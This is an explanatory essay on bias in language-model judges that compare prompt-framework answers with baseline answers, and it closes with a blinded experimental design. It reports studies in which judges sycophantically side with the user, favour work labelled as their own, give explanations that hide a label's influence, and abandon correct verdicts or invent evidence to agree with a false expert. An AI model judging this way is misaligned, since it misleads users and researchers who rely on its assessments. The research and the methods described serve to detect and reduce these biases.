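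An experiment on one small judge model shows how hard it is to separate self-preference from an accurate assessment of its own work. In *Breaking the Mirror*, Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3.1 8B compare its own news summaries with GPT-3.5's, and used three other models to decide which were better. By adding a fixed vector to the judge's internal activations, they reversed up to 97% of the verdicts in which it had wrongly chosen its own summary. But one kind of vector also reversed 87% to 93% of the verdicts in which it had rightly chosen its own. That kind seems to have made the judge less likely to choose its own summaries without making its verdicts fairer.

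For the bakery request, uncertainty may matter more than self-preference, because pricing advice has no answer key. Uncertainty favours neither answer by itself, but it lets labels and the user's hopes influence the evaluation more.

### Removing the writing style

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, studied self-preference without any text written by the models. They started with 200 ready-made sentences, each describing an event, character, setting or style for a story. Ten models from nine developers, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each chose the 20 sentences they considered most useful for a single story. Each model did this 30 times, for a total of 300 selections. The same models then served as judges.

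Every selection drew on the same ready-made sentences, so a judge could not recognise its own phrasing. But the models still differed in what they tended to select. A simple program that compared each selection with the most similar others identified which model had made it 50.7% of the time, against 10% by chance.

In the first experiment, the judges did not know which model had made each selection. Each judge scored all 300 selections three times, on a scale from 1 to 7, for originality, coherence, how much the elements depended on one another, and whether they made a story worth telling. Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores than other models' selections. The difference was significant for Kimi K2.6 (1.09 points), GPT-5.5 (0.86) and Claude Opus 4.7 (0.51). Grok 4.3 and the smaller of two Qwen models scored their own selections significantly lower, by 0.67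 and 0.90 points.

These raw differences can mislead. Nearly every judge gave Kimi's selections high scores, so Kimi may have rated them highly because they were good. Comparing a model's verdict on its own work with other judges' verdicts doesn't account for how strict each judge is in general. In *RefusalBench* (2025), Claude 4 Sonnet passed 88% of its own outputs on one dataset while other models passed 97% of them, and Nova Pro passed all of its own while others passed 84%. Claude may have underrated its own outputs and Nova Pro overrated its own, but Claude could equally be strict and Nova Pro lenient with every model's outputs.

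Chae and colleagues therefore fitted a statistical model that accounts for both problems:

> score = overall average + β × (1 if the selection is the judge's own, otherwise 0) + judge's leniency + selecting model's quality + individual selection's quality

With all ten judges, the remaining self-preference, β, was 0.18 points, with a 95% interval from 0.13 to 0.23. But two judges, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, hardly distinguished between selections. On every criterion, at least 81% of their scores fell on two neighbouring numbers. A judge that gives everything nearly the same mark can appear to favour its own work if other judges mark that work down. Without these two, β was 0.003, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.06. The only remaining effect was that judges scored their own selections slightly lower on originality.

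Dropping judges after seeing their scores is risky, especially when it removes the effect. Another analysis kept all ten judges and allowed self-preference to vary between them. The average effect was not significant, but the interval ran from −0.08 to 0.44, and the judges differed widely. The experiment therefore gives no evidence of a general self-preference, but it doesn't show that each judge is impartial.

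The experiment by Chae and colleagues is also a limited test of familiarity. They argue that a judge should find its own selection the most familiar, so a preference for familiar material should have appeared. That is reasonable if familiarity refers to the choices, but Wataoka and colleagues were concerned with how predictable the wording was, and every selection drew on the same 200 sentences.

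### Labelling work as the judge's own

In the second experiment, the researchers labeled each selection for the judge as either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model". They paired 40 of each judge's own selections with 40 from other models that the judge had scored about equally when the source was hidden. The judge then scored every selection under both labels, so half of the labels were false.

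All ten judges gave higher scores to selections labelled as their own, by 0.43 points on average. Who actually made the selection had almost no effect (0.02 points), as expected after matching the scores. The table shows how much each label changed a judge's average score compared with no label.

| Judge | Labelled the judge's own | Labelled another model's | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | +0.13 | −0.52 | 0.65 |
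| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.30 | −0.34 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | +0.18 | −0.44 | 0.62 |
| Kimi K2.6 | +0.15 | −0.39 | 0.53 |
| Mistral Large 3 | +0.08 | −0.27 | 0.35 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.44 | +0.10 | 0.34 |
| Grok 4.3 | +0.13 | −0.20 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.02 | −0.34 | 0.32 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +0.28 | −0.02 | 0.30 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −0.19 | −0.38 | 0.19 |

Six judges raised their scores for one label and lowered them for the other. Claude and DeepSeek significantly changed their scores only for work labelled as their own, and GPT-5.5 only for work labelled as another model's. Which label affected each judge is less certain than the differences in the last column, because only the prompts with labels included the information that the selecting model had considered the sentences the most useful for a story. Both labelled prompts included it, so it can't explain the gap between their scores.

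The researchers repeated the test on 90 research proposals written by the same ten models, after having Claude Haiku 4.5 rewrite them all in a uniform style. On a 1-to-10 scale, the "own" label raised overall scores by 0.20 points and novelty by 0.24 but lowered feasibility by 0.12. The effect on overall scores was less than half as large as in the story experiment, even though the scale was longer. Proposals are more like business advice than lists of story elements are, so the smaller figure may be the better guide to the bakery case.

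The bakery request uses a label of this kind when it calls the first answer "your standard answer" and the second "the framework-enhanced answer". The word "your" attributes the baseline to the judge, while the user's remark about three months of work ties the other answer to the user. If the effect carries over to a choice between two answers, this wording should help the baseline. The word "enhanced" and the user's evident hopes would favor the other answer, and no experiment shows which influence would be stronger. An author can avoid the problem by leaving out "your".

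An earlier study, *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, used the names of real models, which makes its results harder to interpret. For each of ten titles, ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 each wrote a blog post and then chose the best of the three. Without labels, each model chose its own post between 45% and 50% of the time, whereas an impartial judge would choose it 33% of the time if the posts were equally good. With true labels, Claude chose its own post 60% of the time, while Gemini chose its own only 11% of the time. When Claude's posts were falsely labeled as Gemini's, Claude chose them only 18% of the time.

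A general preference for anything labelled as its own can't explain why Gemini favoured posts less when they carried its own name. The models seem to have treated "Claude" as a mark of quality and "Gemini" as a mark of poor quality. The paper also reports that judges favoured whatever they believed to be their own, but in one of its examples Claude chose its own posts 54% of the time when they were labelled as ChatGPT's. With only ten titles, a few strong or weak posts could account for much of this. Panickssery and colleagues had also swapped authors' names, with mixed results. GPT-4's preference for its own summaries fell from 0.73 to 0.32 on XSUM, but only from 0.94 to 0.89 on the other articles, and Llama 2's hardly changed on either.

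A label can also affect whether a model keeps an earlier answer. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) found that a model was more likely to keep its first answer when the prompt showed it that answer as its own. The effect disappeared when the prompt attributed the answer to another model, with the model changing its mind in 33.2% of cases when the answer was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden. In the bakery conversation, the baseline is the model's first answer, which might give it a similar advantage. But the model also wrote the second answer, so the two cases are only loosely comparable.

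### Models that revise their own work

Some frameworks use self-refinement, in which a model is told to criticise its draft and improve it. The model therefore judges its own work before the user asks for a verdict. In *Pride and Prejudice*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested six models on translation, mathematics and writing text that included given concepts. Each model wrote an answer, listed its faults and revised it. It kept the revision only if its own score went up, and then began another round. The researchers measured self-bias as the average of the model's score minus the true quality, which they estimated with an automatic measure or a human rater.

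Translations from Yoruba into English were scored from −25 to 0, with 0 for a perfect translation. One graduate student rated 50 first drafts and 50 tenth revisions. GPT-4 overrated its first drafts by 8.1 points and its tenth revisions by 14.6, and Gemini's bias grew from 9.6 to 17.6. The translations did not measurably improve according to the student's ratings, although they became more fluent according to an automatic measure.

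One sentence was about mice that were four months old and no longer diabetic. GPT-4's first draft instead described four rats that had developed diabetes, and both GPT-4 and the human rater scored it −11. After two revisions, the draft still described diabetic rats, but "he added" had become "he elaborated". The human rater again gave it −11, while GPT-4 gave it 0, a perfect score.

The bias could grow even if the models' preference for their own work did not. Any judge makes errors, and a process that keeps only the revisions with higher scores will accumulate some that were scored too high by mistake. For example, in the paper, Llama 2 7B's bias was 8.8 points when it scored a single translation of each sentence, but 20.9 for the translations it chose as the best of 32. A framework author who tries many versions and keeps the one with the highest score runs the same risk, even if the judge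 has no self-preference.

Another experiment tested the effect of a model's own style more specifically. Researchers asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini to paraphrase 100 translations by a different system. GPT-4 and Gemini had underrated the originals. The paraphrased translations were generally worse, but all three models rated them more generously relative to their quality. A model can evidently rate a text more generously once it is in the model's own words, even if the text is no better.

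Later work suggests that models fail to improve their answers more because they miss faults than because they refuse to correct them. In *RefineBench* (2025), Llama 3.1 70B fully satisfied the marking checklist on 4.7% of tasks at first and on 4.6% after repeated attempts to improve its answers. When it could see the checklist, its final result rose by 43.6 percentage points. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) tested whether a model accepts a correction to its own draft less often than a fresh model does, using corrections that a program had verified. It found little or no such difference in the four models tested. The instructions were ones that a program can check, so the result may not extend to matters of taste.

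### Which way familiarity would push

No study covered here measures how familiar framework answers and baselines are to a judge, so the direction of any bias has to be inferred. The simplest case is a fresh judge that sees the bakery question and both answers but not the framework. The model writes the baseline in response to that question alone, whereas the framework is meant to make it write something it otherwise wouldn't, so the baseline should usually have the lower perplexity. A judge that favours familiar text would therefore favour the baseline, and a framework answer that won would have won despite that bias.

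The size of the disadvantage should depend on the framework. An instruction to be clear and thorough may hardly change the answer of a model whose answers are usually both. A framework that requires an unusual vocabulary or a strict sequence of steps would move the answer further from the model's normal style. The answer might then also look less like the model's own work, so self-recognition would favor the baseline too.

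In the original conversation, the judge has already read the framework, which could remove or reverse the baseline's advantage because perplexity depends on everything that comes before a text. Seven headed steps are surprising after a plain question about bakery prices, but not after two pages of instructions that ask for them. A framework that makes the model redraft its answer could also bring the answer closer to the model's own style, as paraphrasing did for the translations.

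Self-preference is therefore a weak explanation for a framework's win before a fresh judge, and it could hide a small improvement. If the judge is an open model, an author who suspects this after a narrow loss can use it to calculate the perplexity of both answers, given only the question. If the judge tends to choose the lower-perplexity answer even among pairs that people rate as equally good, the framework may have lost some comparisons because its answers were less familiar. Switching judges may not help, because models trained on similar text can assign low perplexity to the same plain answer.

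## Can a judge ignore a cue when told to?

The bakery user could simply add a sentence to the request, such as "Be impartial, and ignore which answer used my framework." This instruction is hard to follow, because the judge has to give the verdict it would have given without knowing which answer used the framework. People are bad at this. In studies of hindsight bias, people who know how something turned out misjudge what they would have thought beforehand, even when researchers tell them to correct for it.

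Researchers can find out what a model's verdict would have been by sending it the same request without the information. Christian and Mazor (2026) did this with GPT-4.1 and a small open model, Qwen2.5 7B, in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*.

### Telling a model to disregard what it knows

Their first experiment used 65 yes-or-no decisions about a person, such as whether to approve a loan. Each had eight versions, covering two genders and four races, plus a blinded version that mentioned neither and used "they". The researchers measured the log odds of "yes" and calculated the average distance between a model's answers with and without the demographic details.

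| Added instruction | Qwen2.5 7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Consider only a redacted version shown later in the conversation | 3.81 | 7.25 |
| Say what you would have decided without knowing | 5.46 | 9.24 |

Every instruction moved the answers further from the blinded ones, and asking the model to imagine not knowing moved them furthest. Average differences between groups mostly shrank, although both models still favoured Black people under the three simple instructions. With the redacted version in the conversation, no significant difference between groups remained. But fairer averages can hide odd individual decisions. In one scholarship scenario, GPT-4.1 leaned towards male applicants without any instruction and against them when asked to imagine not knowing.

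The distances probably overstate the practical harm. Log odds of 5 and 10 are far apart, but both mean that the model is more than 99% likely to say yes. The blinded prompts also seem to have lacked the extra instruction, so some of the added distance may come from the instruction changing how readily a model says yes to anyone. A framework author would need the instructions to recreate the blinded answer, and the experiment shows that they don't.

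The second experiment is closer to the bakery request, because the cue was which side the user was on. It used 60 disputes, such as one between roommates over washing up. Each prompt contained both people's accounts in full and asked the model to choose a side. Only the order and the headings "my side" and "their side" changed. Calling a position the user's own raised the log odds that the model would support it by 9.34 for GPT-4.1 and 16.10 for Qwen. A rise of 9.34 is enough to raise support from about 1% to 99%.

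Qwen's gap stayed above 11 under every instruction. GPT-4.1's fell to between 2.5 and 6.6 when the researchers told it to ignore which party was the user, or to answer as if it didn't know. When they told it not to be "sycophantic or biased in my favor", the gap became −5.94, a bias against the user. Orne suspected that people would overcorrect similarly once they saw through an experiment. A framework author who adds such an instruction can't tell from the verdict alone whether the judge still favors the framework or is now biased against it.

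### Consulting a copy that hasn't seen the cue

As an alternative, Christian and Mazor gave each model a tool that sends a prompt of the model's choosing to a fresh copy of the model in a new conversation and returns the reply. The model can leave the biasing details out of the prompt, so that the copy answers without seeing them.

The models were unreliable when left to use the tool by themselves. In the demographic experiment, when told to ignore race and gender, GPT-4.1 called the copy 24% of the time and Qwen 30%. GPT-4.1's calls never named the person's race or gender, but a third revealed gender through a pronoun. Some calls left out the question, as if the copy could see the earlier conversation. In the disputes, Qwen almost never used the tool, and both models often sent too little information.

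The researchers therefore wrote the redacted prompts themselves. For the disputes, they replaced "my side" and "their side" with random letters, as in "Person D's side". They then showed the original model each reply the copy could have given and combined the results:

> P(final A) = P(copy says A) × P(final A if copy says A) + P(copy says B) × P(final A if copy says B)

In the demographic experiment, the answers came closer to the blinded ones than with no instruction, and no significant group bias remained. In the disputes, sycophancy fell far below its level under any instruction but stayed significant, because the models sometimes overrode the copy. GPT-4.1 did so in 21% of cases, overriding 17% of replies that favoured the user and 24% of those that favoured the other party. Qwen overrode 6% and 11%, respectively. The paper gives Qwen's overall rate as 15%, which is inconsistent with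 those two rates because an overall rate can't be higher than both.

Christian and Mazor conclude that the models were sometimes knowingly sycophantic. A simpler explanation is that the model treats the copy's one-word reply as advice and combines it with its own leaning, which the user's identity has already shifted. For a framework test, it hardly matters which explanation is true, because the informed model adds nothing to the copy's verdict and the user can use that verdict alone.

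*System 2 Attention (is something you might need too)* (2023) was an early argument for redaction. In its sycophancy experiments, Llama 2 70B first extracted the part of a prompt that was not the user's opinion, then answered from that part. According to the paper, irrelevant text left in the prompt may still affect the answer. The redacted version in Christian and Mazor's table had this weakness because the original scenario was still in the conversation.

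### Swapped labels and placebo labels

Both of these experiments hid who a person was. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, varied the labels on the texts under comparison, which is closer to the "framework-enhanced" case. Their judges were five small open models with between 7 and 9 billion parameters. Each compared two summaries of a document, for 1,000 documents, under five conditions:

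- **Blind:** the summaries had no labels.
- **True:** summary 1 was labelled "LLM", for large language model, and summary 2 "TradML", for older software that copies sentences from the source.
- **Swapped:** the labels changed places.
- **Placebo:** the summaries carried credible-looking badges that said nothing about quality.
- **Reveal-after:** the judge decided with swapped labels, then saw the true ones and could revise its verdict.

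In most of the experiments, one language model wrote both summaries as paraphrases of each other, so "true" only refers to the original arrangement. Two people checked 100 pairs, and one judged 94 to be ties while the other judged 92. This resembles testing a framework that makes no real difference, where one model has written two equally good answers but one has the better label.

The simplest protocol asked for a verdict and a brief explanation. The table shows how many of the 1,000 comparisons summary 1 won.

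| Judge | Blind | True labels | Swapped labels | Placebo labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 540 | 1,000 | 800 | 960 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 470 | 860 | 760 | 680 |
| Mistral 7B | 550 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 460 | 750 | 750 | 230 |
| Zephyr 7B | 510 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 920 |

These direct judges never called a tie, although the prompt allowed ties. If a judge always picks a winner between two nearly equal texts, a very slight preference can decide every comparison. The rise from 540 to 1,000 therefore means that a framework with no effect could win every comparison because of its name, though not that a label would outweigh a real difference in quality.

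### Did the direct judges follow the labels?

Tapwal and colleagues summarise the effect of labels in an anchoring score:

> anchoring = movement towards the favoured answer ÷ (movement towards the favoured answer + movement towards the other answer + movement into ties)

The score counts only increases over the blind condition. Under true labels, the favoured answer is summary 1, and all five direct judges scored 1.00, the maximum. Under swapped labels, the favoured answer should be summary 2, and the same judges scored about zero. The main text concludes that misleading labels hardly anchored these judges.

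Gemma's choices of summary 1 rose from 540 to 800 when the labels were swapped. This was a large change, but the score does not count changes in that direction. All five judges favoured summary 1 under both arrangements, whereas a judge that followed the labels should have favoured a different summary under each.

One possible explanation is that any pair of labels pushes the judges towards the summary in the first slot, while without labels they split almost evenly. Qwen's switch to summary 2 under placebo labels doesn't fit this well. The paper's statement that it randomised the order of the summaries doesn't fit well either, because a preference for the first slot would then have helped both summaries about equally.

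Another possible explanation is that the tables record labels instead of texts. If "summary 1" means whichever summary was labelled "LLM", the judges followed that label in both conditions, and they scored zero because the scoring counted movement in the wrong direction. The appendix partly supports this. It says that 1 still stands for "LLM" in the swapped condition, and that the direct judges favoured the side the misleading label indicated. But elsewhere it describes the same judges as moving away from that label.

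A programming error that left the labels unswapped is less likely to be the full explanation, because the researchers ran the judges at a setting meant to make replies repeatable, and Gemma and Llama still gave different counts in the two conditions. The tables do seem to contain at least one mix-up. For Qwen with a structured prompt, the paper reports a shift of 66.6 points towards the favoured answer under swapped labels. That figure exactly matches the rise in its choices of summary 2 under placebo labels, from 104 to 770. Under swapped labels, those choices fell to 42.

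The reveal-after condition could have helped decide between these explanations. Direct judges changed between 76% and 85% of their verdicts when they saw the true labels. If the paper counted changes in which text won, this result favours label-following, since a judge that always picked the first slot would have had no reason to change. But being told that the earlier labels were wrong may itself prompt a change, much as models gave way to a user's bare assertion in *Challenging the Evaluator*. The study had no control in which the judge learned that the labels had been right.

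Label-following is probably the better explanation, given the randomised order and what larger studies have found about labels, but the published counts don't prove it. A clear answer would require swapping labels and positions separately and reporting all four combinations for each pair.

### Fixing the evidence before the verdict

Tapwal and colleagues also tested two more elaborate protocols. In the structured one, the judge considered accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding. In the other, called Proof-Before-Preference, the judge first wrote notes on each criterion and quoted passages to support them, without saying which summary was better. It could not edit these notes afterwards. It then scored both summaries from 0 to 5 on each criterion using only the notes, and added up the scores to reach a verdict.

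The table gives the lowest and highest results among the five judges.

| Protocol | Ties in 1,000, blind | Ties in 1,000, true labels | Wins for summary 1, true labels | Verdicts changed after the reveal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0 | 0 | 750–1,000 | 76–85% |
| Structured | 710–840 | 76–215 | 660–920 | 76–82% |
| Proof-Before-Preference | 824–937 | 825–925 | 39–90 | 5–22% |

Judges using the structured protocol correctly called most pairs ties until labels were added, then picked a winner in most of them, usually summary 1. Listing criteria seems to have given the judges more ways to justify a preference without protecting them from the cue. The structured judges were also the most easily swayed by padding and a more assertive tone.

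With Proof-Before-Preference, labels made almost no difference, whether true, swapped or placebo. Padding and assertiveness shifted verdicts by at most 2 percentage points. But nearly all of these verdicts were ties, and a judge that calls almost everything a tie can't show much bias. Two similar summaries will often get the same total when a judge marks them in whole numbers. The label tests used pairs that deserved a tie, so they don't show whether the protocol would detect an improvement from a framework that really helped.

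There is some reason to doubt that it would. *Evidence Lock Before Commitment* (Singh, 2026) tested a similar protocol with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 on 1,500 pairs of answers, using pairs where people had preferred one answer over the other. In the locked version, the model wrote down the evidence in one call, then chose a winner from these notes in a second call without seeing the answers.

| Protocol | Agreement with people, Claude | Agreement with people, GPT-5 |
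|---|---|---|
| Ordinary verdict | 75.3% | 75.8% |
| Criteria, evidence and verdict in one call | 76.0% | 75.6% |
| Evidence locked, then verdict from the notes alone | 71.7% | 70.0% |
| Each answer assessed separately, then verdict from the notes alone | 67.3% | 69.2% |

Locking the evidence also made verdicts depend more on the order of the answers. Swapping the answers changed 18.9% of Claude's verdicts, up from 10.9% without locking, and 15.9% of GPT-5's, up from 8.3%. Singh suggests that the notes left out distinctions that the second call could not recover. Any extra ties would also have lowered the agreement, because people had picked a winner in every pair.

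The two results are compatible because Singh didn't test labels, and Tapwal and colleagues didn't measure agreement with people on pairs of unequal quality. Evidence-first judging may resist a label and still be worse at choosing the better answer. The judge sees the labels while it writes its notes, so a label could affect which passages it quotes. A user who wants written evidence to check later can get it and the verdict in a single call with little loss of accuracy, but Singh's results give no evidence that this would protect against labels.

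### Warning the judge about a particular cue

A warning can be more specific than a request to be impartial. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, the cue was a false note that an expert had already reviewed the work and reached a verdict. The researchers tried four remedies on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and counted how often the cue made a correct verdict wrong and how often it made a wrong one correct.

| Remedy | Correct verdicts made wrong | Wrong verdicts corrected |
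|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 30% |
| One-line warning that stated verdicts may be unreliable | 5% | 12% |
| Checklist that requires specific evidence for each requirement | 16% | 19% |
| Advice distilled from the judge's past runs | 8% | 13% |
| Second pass that rejects verdicts of failure without specific evidence | 16% | 29% |

The one-line warning worked best, and the checklist hardly helped. The paper treats the lost corrections as a serious drawback, but they matter less in a framework test. This is because the researchers always made the cue contradict the judge's earlier verdict, so it was right whenever the judge had been wrong, while the bakery user's hopes have no such connection with the truth. A stronger reservation is that the researchers knew exactly what the cue would be when they wrote the warning.

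Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, found that warnings also helped against cues inside the answers. In one test, wrong answers cited invented studies and correct answers cited nothing. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the correct answer 78.8% of the time with an ordinary prompt and 90.6% when the prompt warned it about signs of authority. Gemma 4 26B improved from 51.0% to 74.8%. But the benefit depended on the bias. A warning about position bias slightly reduced Claude's consistency when the answers changed places, from 87.4% to 85.6%.

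They also had judges criticise their own verdicts and then decide again. Verdicts improved in 20 of 21 combinations of model and bias, but self-criticism was less effective than the warning against false authority. Of the 106 verdicts that Claude initially got wrong, self-criticism corrected 28 and the warning corrected 62. The judge often identified the citation as fabricated and the claim as false, yet still described its verdict as unbiased. A judge that has just preferred the framework answer might likewise approve its own verdict.

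An accurate explanation of why a cue is unreliable may work better than an order to disregard it. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, asked judges whether answers cited technical standards that newer ones had replaced. The judges saw short descriptions of both documents and a record of replacements from which the researchers had deleted half the entries. Where an entry was missing, the record listed the old document as still in force. Of 24 such outdated citations, Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 23 from the descriptions alone and only one with the faulty record. GPT-5.5 fell from 23 to nine, Claude Opus 4.5 from 17 to nine, and Gemma 4 26B from 13 to zero.

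A warning that the record was incomplete and might omit replacements restored most of the lost catches for every judge except Gemma, which recovered at most five of its 13. False alarms also returned, which suggests that the judges were again working from the descriptions. Kapetanovic and colleagues told GPT-4.1 to disregard earlier scores, and that instruction failed on a summary task but helped on marketing messages. The studies differ in too many ways to attribute the different results to wording alone, and a warning that works for one model and task may not work for another.

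A warning can also make a judge call too many ties. Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, gave GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4-Flash pairs of answers in which one displayed citations or source labels. With an ordinary prompt, GPT-5.5 chose the answer with citations in 85.8% of pairs from one dataset, although both answers had the same content. Stronger instructions to ignore such displays could stop worse answers with citations from winning. But they also made the judges call ties when one answer left out a necessary reasoning step and human raters clearly preferred the other. Frameworks usually promise moderate improvements of this size. An author who sees many ties after adding a strict warning can't tell whether the framework had no effect or the warning made the judge miss a real improvement.

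### Why the judge's reasons don't settle the matter

Reading a judge's explanation may not reveal whether a cue influenced its verdict. In the label experiments, judges often changed their verdicts in response to the labels but rarely mentioned the labels in their explanations. Marioriyad and colleagues treat this pattern as evidence that the explanations are unfaithful.

A judge's explanation can mislead even if everything in it is true. Suppose the framework answer to the bakery question is thorough and the baseline answer is practical. A judge that prefers the framework answer because of its name can praise its thoroughness. If the names were swapped, the judge could choose the other answer and praise its practicality. Both explanations would be true, but neither would mention that the name influenced the choice.

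Tapwal and colleagues found that even when a judge reached the same verdict with and without labels, the wording of its explanation often changed substantially. With Mistral, about 43% of these explanations used language that matched the label. For three of the other judges, the share was at most 10%, so an explanation that doesn't match the label doesn't prove that the label had no influence.

A judge can investigate more carefully and still give a dishonest explanation. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, judges could run code and query databases. When the cue overturned a correct verdict, other models compared the judge's work with and without the cue. In 67% of these cases for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 75% for Claude Opus 4.7, the judge had collected the evidence and stated the right conclusion, then reversed itself to agree with the supposed expert. One judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database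 had been copied correctly and still marked the work as failed. In other cases, mostly with smaller models, the judge invented evidence or an extra requirement to support its new verdict, which might convince a reader who saw only the explanation.

Both Claude judges were also more likely to be swayed by the cue when they had investigated for longer. This doesn't prove that investigating made them more susceptible, because difficult cases may both take longer and leave more room for doubt. But it does suggest that asking a judge to investigate more is a poor substitute for removing the cue.

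### Taking the cue out

A user who knows enough about a cue to warn the judge can usually delete it instead. The bakery user can call the answers A and B and leave out the months of work, which takes no more effort than writing a warning. Deleting a label doesn't lose information about the answers, as locked notes do, or encourage ties, as a strict rubric does. Warnings are more useful for cues that are part of the answers, such as an invented citation or a confident tone.

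Users can try to remove those as well, but only by rewriting the answers. Zhao and colleagues used one call to record each answer's conclusion, reasoning and gaps without the citation display, and a second to compare the two records. The judges then again recognised the better answer in 96.5% to 100% of cases. Singh's judges also worked from records instead of the original answers, but they became less accurate. The results may differ because Zhao and colleagues knew which flaw they had planted and designed the records to preserve it. A framework author rarely knows in advance where an improvement will appear, so a rewriting step could remove the improvement the test is meant to measure.

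## How can a blinded experiment separate quality from compliance?

A user can quickly remove the labels and hopeful remarks from a request, but still gets only one verdict on one question. To test whether a framework generally improves answers, an author needs a blind comparison of framework answers with baselines across many questions. The author then repeats the comparison with one thing changed, such as the labels, and measures how much the win rate changes.

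| The judge reads | The request reveals | The result measures |
|---|---|---|
| Framework answer and baseline | Nothing | The difference the judge sees between the answers |
| Framework answer and baseline | True labels | That difference plus the label effect |
| Framework answer and baseline | Swapped labels | That difference minus the label effect |
| Framework answer and sham answer | Nothing | What the framework's active ingredient adds |
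| Sham answer and baseline | Nothing | What any similar-looking prompt adds |
| Two baseline answers | One false "framework-enhanced" label | The label effect alone |
| No answers | The whole request | Whether the request gives away the expected winner |

A sham framework is a control prompt that matches the framework in length and appearance but lacks the part that is supposed to make it work. A sham answer is what the model writes with that prompt.

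### Fix the tasks and the analysis

The author should choose the tasks before the model writes any answers. The tasks should be questions that people want answered, and none should come from the set used to develop the framework. The author should also write a plan that specifies the main comparison, the number of tasks, and how to handle refusals, unfinished answers and ties. For example, a tie could count as half a win for each side.

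Hu, Sandhu and Wasif (2026), in *PROMPT*, set out a protocol of this kind for prompts used in medicine. They fixed their prompts, test images, hypotheses and decision rules in advance, and stored a digital fingerprint of each prompt file so that any later change could be detected. In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to work out which way up a mammogram was. It was right 73.4% of the time with the full prompt and 59.4% with a control prompt.

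The plan required a gain of at least 15 percentage points and a 95% interval entirely above zero. The gain was 14.1 points, with an interval from −3.1 to 29.7, so Hu and colleagues reported that the result did not support their hypothesis. A different analysis, which they chose afterwards, gave an interval from 3.5 to 24.6. Without a plan, an author could have published only the second interval.

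### Write each answer in a fresh conversation

For each task, the model writes two answers, each in a new conversation. The baseline conversation contains only the question, and the framework conversation contains the question and the framework. Both use the same model, settings and length limit, with memory off. The author keeps the first answer from each, even if it is disappointing.

Separate conversations remove the telltale sequence of the bakery example, but the framework's text still creates expectations, so the experiment also needs a sham. A script can send all the requests in random order so that an unannounced model update halfway through affects both kinds of answer.

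The author then removes mentions of the framework from the answers, such as "Following the seven-step method" or the special name of a step. Searching for a fixed list of such phrases is better than editing by hand, because an author who knows which answer is which may polish one more than the other. The author should apply the same list to both kinds of answer, and shouldn't remove headings or shorten the text, since the headings and length are part of the answer the user would receive.

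### Judge the pairs blind

The judge receives the question, two answers labeled A and B, a short list of criteria and permission to call a tie. The request doesn't mention a framework, its author or the purpose of the comparison. The experimenter starts a new conversation for each pair and randomizes which answer comes first.

Randomising the order of answers still matters with many judges. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), eight models compared answers that contained advertising, then compared them again in the opposite order. On average, 31.4% of the verdicts were inconsistent, and the rate was 24.4% for even the most consistent model. Randomising doesn't remove this position bias, but it spreads the bias roughly evenly between framework answers and baselines. Judging every pair in both orders spreads it exactly evenly.

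Using judges from several developers is also worthwhile. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, listed 15 comparisons between models whose winners seemed predictable, for instance because one model was a newer generation. Gemini 2.5 Pro confirmed 12 of the 15 in all ten runs, but only eight held up with every judge that assessed them. Repeating the test with Gemini alone would not have revealed this. Extra votes help little if the judges all make the same mistakes, so *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) tests panels of different judges separately from panels made of one judge sampled repeatedly.

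Human raters are slower and more expensive, but they can check a random subset of the pairs. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026), three people labelled each item without seeing one another's labels, and the majority decided. The researchers shuffled the items so that the raters couldn't tell which system had produced them or which ones belonged together. This procedure would transfer easily to business advice, except that raters would need to see whole answers instead of the single sentences used in that study.

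### Measure the noise first

A judge may change its verdict even when the request stays the same. If 10% of the verdicts change after a label swap, this means little until the experimenter knows how many would have changed without the swap. The experiment should therefore begin with a pilot in which each judge sees perhaps 30 blind pairs, five times each.

Even a modestly uncertain judge will change its answer fairly often between runs. If it picks the framework answer on a task with probability p, two runs will disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). When p is 0.9, they disagree 18% of the time.

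The noise differs between judges. Ayyagari ran four judges ten times each with temperature, which controls randomness, set to zero. On the benchmark Arena-Hard, Claude Haiku 4.5 reversed 0.13% of its verdicts and Gemini 2.5 Pro reversed 4.9%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reversed between 5% and 10% across the benchmarks. Higher temperatures add noise. Norman and colleagues cite earlier studies in which repeated verdicts agreed more than 95% of the time at temperature zero, but as little as 70% at temperature one.

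In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini judge 29 pairs of good answers 50 times each at the default temperature. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the judge's majority verdict for that pair. It took an average of 11 runs to have a 95% chance of matching the majority from all 50. Some of these reversals may reflect position bias, because the order of the answers also varied between runs. Both judges are small and old by current standards, but the answers were closely matched, like those a framework with a modest benefit would produce.

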